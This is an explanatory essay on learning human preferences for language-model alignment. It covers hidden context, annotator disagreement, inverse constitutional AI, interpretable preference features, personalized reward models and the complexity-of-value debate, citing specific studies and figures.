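Whether the detailed answer is the wrong choice depends on how much people care. If the brief answer is worth 10 to the 60% and nothing to the rest, and the detailed answer is worth 1 to everyone, the brief answer is better, with an average value of 6 against 1. If the brief answer is worth only 2 to the 60% and still nothing to the rest, and the detailed answer is worth 1 to the 60% and 10 to the rest, the detailed answer is better, with an average of 4.6 against 1.2. People's choices between the two answers are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from such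 data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey and Tamez, 2026) starts from the same limitation.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring options that many people find acceptable over options that some people strongly support. That can be reasonable when everyone has to receive the same answer. It is harder to defend in an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly well-off students to leave out information about a grant for low-income students. The information is a slight inconvenience to most users, but a few may be unable to afford college without it.

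Hidden context does little harm if it adds independent noise of the same kind to every option, because the learned ranking still usually matches the ranking by average value. Ordinary indecision is therefore much less of a problem than a group with different needs.

The Borda result also assumes that the data show how the population divides on each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if only one person labels each pair, the learned ranking respects the majority in every comparison. But the "majority" here is just the person who labeled the pair, and most users may disagree with them.

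One remedy is to estimate a range of values for each option instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on comparisons in which some labels reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers scored each response by the low end of its estimated range, that figure fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring responses by the middle of the range gave 32%, so estimating a range did not reduce harmful choices unless the low end was used.

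Newer methods use whatever context the developer can record. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral choices about humanitarian aid, has several sets of weights and uses recorded features to decide how to combine them. Brodkey and Tamez point out that chatbots with user accounts already store custom instructions and memories, so they can treat users differently. Using context makes the description of preferences longer. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, and learning a separate policy for each would leave very little data for each one. Brodkey and Tamez look for methods whose requirements grow only modestly with the number of groups.

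### Is a bias a mistake or a preference?

Recording the context improves predictions, but it does not show which context reveals what people really want. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, most people chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but not when they were described as deaths. A model that takes the wording as an input can predict both results, but a health official could not use those predictions to determine which programme these people prefer.

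One answer is that a bias is an error, and an AI system should remove its effects before acting. This is convincing when the person is wrong about a fact. The student wanted to finish the paper on time, and players who misjudge gravity do not want to crash. Shah and colleagues describe how a system that interpreted the student's behaviour as a love of late-night writing might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

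Alternatively, a bias can be part of what the person wants. Someone who pays 25 for a 10% chance of 100 may know the odds and enjoy the hope of winning, or want to avoid regretting a missed prize. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox by Slovic and Tversky, in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A system that corrected every departure from expected utility theory would impose a standard that some people reject even after thinking about it.

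Neither answer works for every bias. A reasonable test is whether people change their choice once they understand the facts, and whether they still endorse the change later. This test isn't neutral, because explanations can persuade as well as inform. It also assumes that considered choices are a better guide than quick ones, a normative claim that many people would accept but that choices alone cannot establish.

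A system does not always need to know whether a pattern in someone's choices is an error or a preference. For example, an assistant might have to choose between a 10% chance of 100 and a sure amount for a person who overweights small probabilities. The gamble is worth 10 to this person if the overweighting is an error and 25 if it is a preference. On either view, the assistant should gamble if the sure amount is below 10 and take the sure amount if it is above 25. It needs to ask only if the sure amount is between 10 and 25.

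## How much structure is there in the preferences used to train language models?

A stated gamble consists of payoffs and probabilities, so a model of choice only has to learn how people weigh them. When companies collect preferences to train language models, people pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, usually without saying why. The replies may differ in length, tone, accuracy, layout and many other respects.

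*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State to illustrate the problem. People assume the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first alphabetically. A standard reward model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

A model of these preferences must therefore supply the relevant features as well as their weights, so the length of a rule does not show how much is needed to apply it. "Prefer the more polite reply" is only five words long, but a reader must be able to recognise politeness to use it, whereas calculating expected value takes only arithmetic.

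### Agreement and the ceiling for reward models

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tests models that judge generated music. Pairs of annotators agreed about 75% of the time, both on which clip followed the instructions better and on which was better music. A reward model matched the annotators' choices 74% of the time on instructions and 78% on musical quality.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because it can always predict the more popular option. If every comparison splits people 85 to 15, two people agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and the best model is right 85% of the time. If half of the comparisons are unanimous and the rest split evenly, two people also agree 75% of the time, but the best model is right only 75% of the time. So the highest possible accuracy for a model with no information about individuals is between 75% and 85%, and the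 music model can improve by at most 7 to 11 points.

Scientists agree less. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that reviewers of 26,731 conference submissions agreed on the better of two submissions only 61% of the time. Reward models trained on scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability predicted the higher-rated of two items with 62–69% accuracy. The study treats 61% as a minimum that a reliable model should exceed. However, the same scientist rated both items in each of the reward models' pairs, while the conference scores came from different reviewers, who may use the scale differently.

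Low accuracy can also mean that the reward model is weak. *DualEval* (2026) scored two reward models on the same comparisons of chatbot replies. The weaker one predicted the human winner 57% of the time on coding and 71% on maths, while the other reached 74% and 88%. About 17 points of the weaker model's error in each subject were therefore avoidable.

These figures also depend on which comparisons researchers keep. *DualEval* and the study of scientists both left out ties, which can account for much of the apparent disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, only one of them called a tie. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark covering text, images and other media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree. Accuracy on the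 remaining samples will overstate how predictable ordinary comparisons are.

### Asking the same annotator again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. If every change was a switch from one reply to the other, even a perfect model of each person's tendencies could predict only 68–80% of their choices.

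People made the same choice again 74% of the time when they had first called a reply much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. These percentages imply 34 of 46 comparisons and 17 of 29, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the pattern for gambles, where people reverse close choices most often. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons, which makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the close choices that a chatbot has to make.

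### Carelessness, ambiguity and disagreement

Labels can conflict because annotators don't read carefully, the question is ambiguous, or people want different things. Asking annotators the same question again helps separate these causes. Suppose people contradict their own earlier answers on 20% of comparisons and contradict each other on 35%. The corresponding squared errors are half these rates, 0.10 and 0.175. Variation within people therefore contributes 0.10, and stable differences between them contribute the remaining 0.075.

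Some of those stable differences may still come from ambiguity. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a chatbot with a reward model.) Both annotators can be consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Researchers can detect these differences in interpretation by interviewing annotators or by comparing how groups answer related questions.

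Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset of ratings by about 1,500 people in 75 countries. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real opinion, in 14 the person had constructed one on the spot, and in four the person had misunderstood the task. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view.

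The researchers inferred these causes from the content and looked only at inconsistent cases, so the counts do not show how common each cause is overall. Carelessness could also produce erratic scores for a greeting, but it probably does not explain all the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

People's ratings also depend on how a prompt is worded. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the same person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The scale could account for part of the link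 between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Layout is a clearer case of real disagreement. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed Community Alignment, a dataset from 15,000 people in five countries. Most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Annotators disagreed more about this than about any other feature studied.

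### From comparisons to principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge replies. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. They start with people's choices and look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that best allows a language model to reproduce them:

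maximise agreement(original choices, model's choices given c), with |c| ≤ n

Their method has four main steps:

1. A language model sees one comparison at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons.
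4. The algorithm discards principles that rarely apply and keeps those with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect predictions.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons each judged by four people. They derived five principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. They also repeated the test with every label reversed. The table shows how often GPT-4o reproduced the majority's choice.

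| Method | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without principles | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-4o with five principles | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-4o without principles, answers reversed | 28% | 72% |

The principles slightly reduced accuracy on the original labels, because GPT-4o's preferences already mostly matched the annotators'. They greatly improved accuracy on the reversed labels. But reversing GPT-4o's unaided answers worked even better, and specifying that reversal takes only one bit. Most of the information needed to predict these choices was therefore in the language model rather than in the list of principles.

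A list may be more useful for describing people with unusual preferences. For one group in PRISM that liked concise replies, accuracy was 77% with the group's own constitution, 58% without one and 50% with another group's. However, the researchers tested this constitution on the same 30 comparisons they used to write it.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their compression loses information and that quite different constitutions can fit equally well.

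### The list and its reader

A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of combining up to 30 principles, on three datasets with six language models. It also tested a refined method that discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons.

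| How the principles decide | Original method | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and chooses | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote reached the same verdict only 73% of the time. Refining the principles raised this to 78% and almost closed the gap in accuracy, so better principles leave less to the reader's interpretation. Even so, when two language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with about 80% when the same model judged twice.

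The decision tree's poor result shows again how much a description's length depends on the language it is written in. A majority vote takes one line to state, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree for an exact majority of d principles needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves, or 32,768 leaves for 31 principles.

The principles also save little space. If a model is right 65% of the time and assigns that probability to every prediction, recording a choice takes 0.93 bits instead of 1. If each principle takes 50 bits to state, a list of 30 saves space overall only after about 23,000 comparisons, even without counting the bits needed to describe the language model that reads it.

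### A few interpretable features

Movva and colleagues looked for features without asking a language model to guess people's reasons. They first turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A sparse autoencoder then described the difference between two embeddings using 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical comparison. A language model named the features, such as "uses emojis", only after the autoencoder had found them. A simple regression estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

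Across seven datasets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A 3-billion-parameter reward model reached 0.766. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applied the same kind of method to six datasets, likewise found that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal.

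This is good evidence that a few features drive many of these choices, at least for subjective questions, since Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. Annotators' written explanations also matched at least one of the four active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features.

The weights generalize less well across datasets than the features do. Jokes helped a reply on Reddit but hurt it in a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points, apparently because it was irrelevant to the prompts, not because annotators opposed it. A reward model that learned to penalize mentions of sustainability would misjudge replies when the topic was relevant.

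Wojtowicz and colleagues first had a language model propose ten dimensions for moral dilemmas, such as privacy and respect for tradition, and ten for films. They then estimated each person's weights on these dimensions from 20 choices. Predictions were more accurate than with ten random directions in the same embeddings, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. The named dimensions also did at least about as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most.

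Fifteen named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between chatbot replies, whereas the ten dilemma dimensions covered 15% of the variation between dilemma options. Chatbot replies therefore differ in many ways, but people's preferences about them could still be simple, because people may ignore most of the differences.

Some participants could also confirm or remove the model's inferences about them. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films, although people in both groups preferred the resulting summaries. People may therefore prefer one description of their tastes to another even when it predicts their choices no better.

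### People as mixtures of shared components

A single reward model averages out opposed tastes, such as those for formal and casual replies, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains. Low-rank reward models give each person u their own mixture of K shared components:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 r₁(x, y) + … + w_uK r_K(x, y)

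Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, each r is a shared component and each w is a personal weight. The Bradley–Terry rule turns differences in reward into choice probabilities. For a new person, the model keeps the components fixed and learns only K weights.

*LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) both use this approach. The default versions compared in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had 8 and 16 components, respectively. But the number depends partly on how a model defines its weights. LoRe does not allow negative weights, so it needs separate components for formality and casualness, while a model that allows them needs only one.

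The evidence that eight components are enough has weakened. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a bug in LoRe's released code. The code formatted the rejected replies as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left the chosen replies as ordinary text, so the model could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

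They then built a model that splits each person's weights into an average shared by everyone and a personal deviation from it. The table shows the model's accuracy on Community Alignment.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not trained on these data | 64% |
| LoRe with the bug fixed | 61% |
| New model with shared and personal weights | 67% |
| New model with shared weights only | 67% |

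Personal weights gave no measurable improvement, whether the model had one component or 20, and they did not help on PRISM either. For new people, Eldagla and colleagues learned the weights from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. None of these improved on the shared weights, and with five comparisons accuracy was 1.2 points lower. Small samples contain little information about a person, since 20 comparisons provide at most 20 bits, or 2.5 bits for each of eight weights.

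The method can find strong differences between people. When Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 people with conflicting tastes, a person's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared set. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that weaker differences, or differences that the embeddings represent in another way, could still exist.

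Movva and colleagues did find a small personal effect in Community Alignment. They adjusted only the weight on paragraphs versus lists for each person, which raised AUC by up to 1.1 points with 16 conversations per person. The two results are compatible, because a model that learns several weights at once can easily miss a small difference in one well-chosen feature. The shared model is still wrong about a third of the time, and some of those errors may come from differences between people that this method cannot recover.

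### Short profiles

A written description can replace the weights. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses a language model to summarise the values behind a person's earlier ratings in a few sentences. These profiles kept at least 70% of the ratings' useful information about the person and were more informative than demographic data.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts from a questionnaire instead. A representative sample of 959 people in the United States rated how similar they were to each of 57 described people, from 1 to 6. The researchers converted each person's answers into 19 scores, one for each value in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list. A person's 57 answers contain at most 147 bits, so they are a very short description of that person, though they record what people think of themselves and not what they choose.

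*Rethinking Personalized Generation* suggests that a user's profile can replace labelled comparisons. A language model used the profile to write several replies, and a small ranking model picked one. The ranking model used no comparisons from that user but performed as well as the best method that did. As with principles, such a profile is short only because the model reading it has already learned a lot about how people's tastes are related.

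### Are human values too complex to write down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is the best-known advocate of the complexity-of-value thesis, which holds that human values have no short description. In this view, evolution gave people many separate desires that no simple principle unites. He also argues that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part could ruin the result. For example, a powerful AI system with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one excellent experience.

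Critics reply that language models learn human values easily. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary situations much as people do, so developers would not have to write down human values. Yudkowsky and others answered that they had always expected capable systems to understand human values, and that the hard part is making a system act on them.

The two sides are partly discussing different lengths. If K(V) is the length of the shortest program that states human values V, and M is a language model, then up to a small constant

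K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M)

The last term is the extra information needed by someone who already has the model. The results on principles and profiles concern only this term. They support the critics, because GPT-4o predicted 73% of the majority's choices in AlpacaEval without any list. However, developers had already trained GPT-4o on human feedback, so the model already contained part of the description.

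The thesis is about K(V), and language models give only a very loose upper bound on it. A reward model with 3 billion parameters takes about 50 billion bits to write down at 16 bits per parameter. As with Centaur, most of those bits probably encode language and facts, and nobody knows how many encode values. A short list that works only when combined with such a model is therefore no evidence against the thesis.

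Accuracy on ordinary comparisons also doesn't test whether value is fragile. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can reveal preferences only about features that differ between the replies. Hardly any annotators have to choose between a varied life and endless repetition, so a reward model could predict nearly every label correctly without capturing people's dislike of boredom.

Their analysis of LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, comes closer to testing Yudkowsky's argument. Refusing a request made a reply 31 percentage points less likely to win, and users often preferred a reply that complied with a harmful request. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where random guessing would score 25%. A model can thus learn from real human choices and still be badly wrong about something important, as the argument would predict.

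The repair was simple, which supports the critics. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, and the safety score rose to 46% without a measurable loss elsewhere. They could describe the correction with one feature and a change of sign because the model's representations already distinguished refusals from other replies. But treating the users' votes as mistakes was a normative assumption that could not be derived from the votes.
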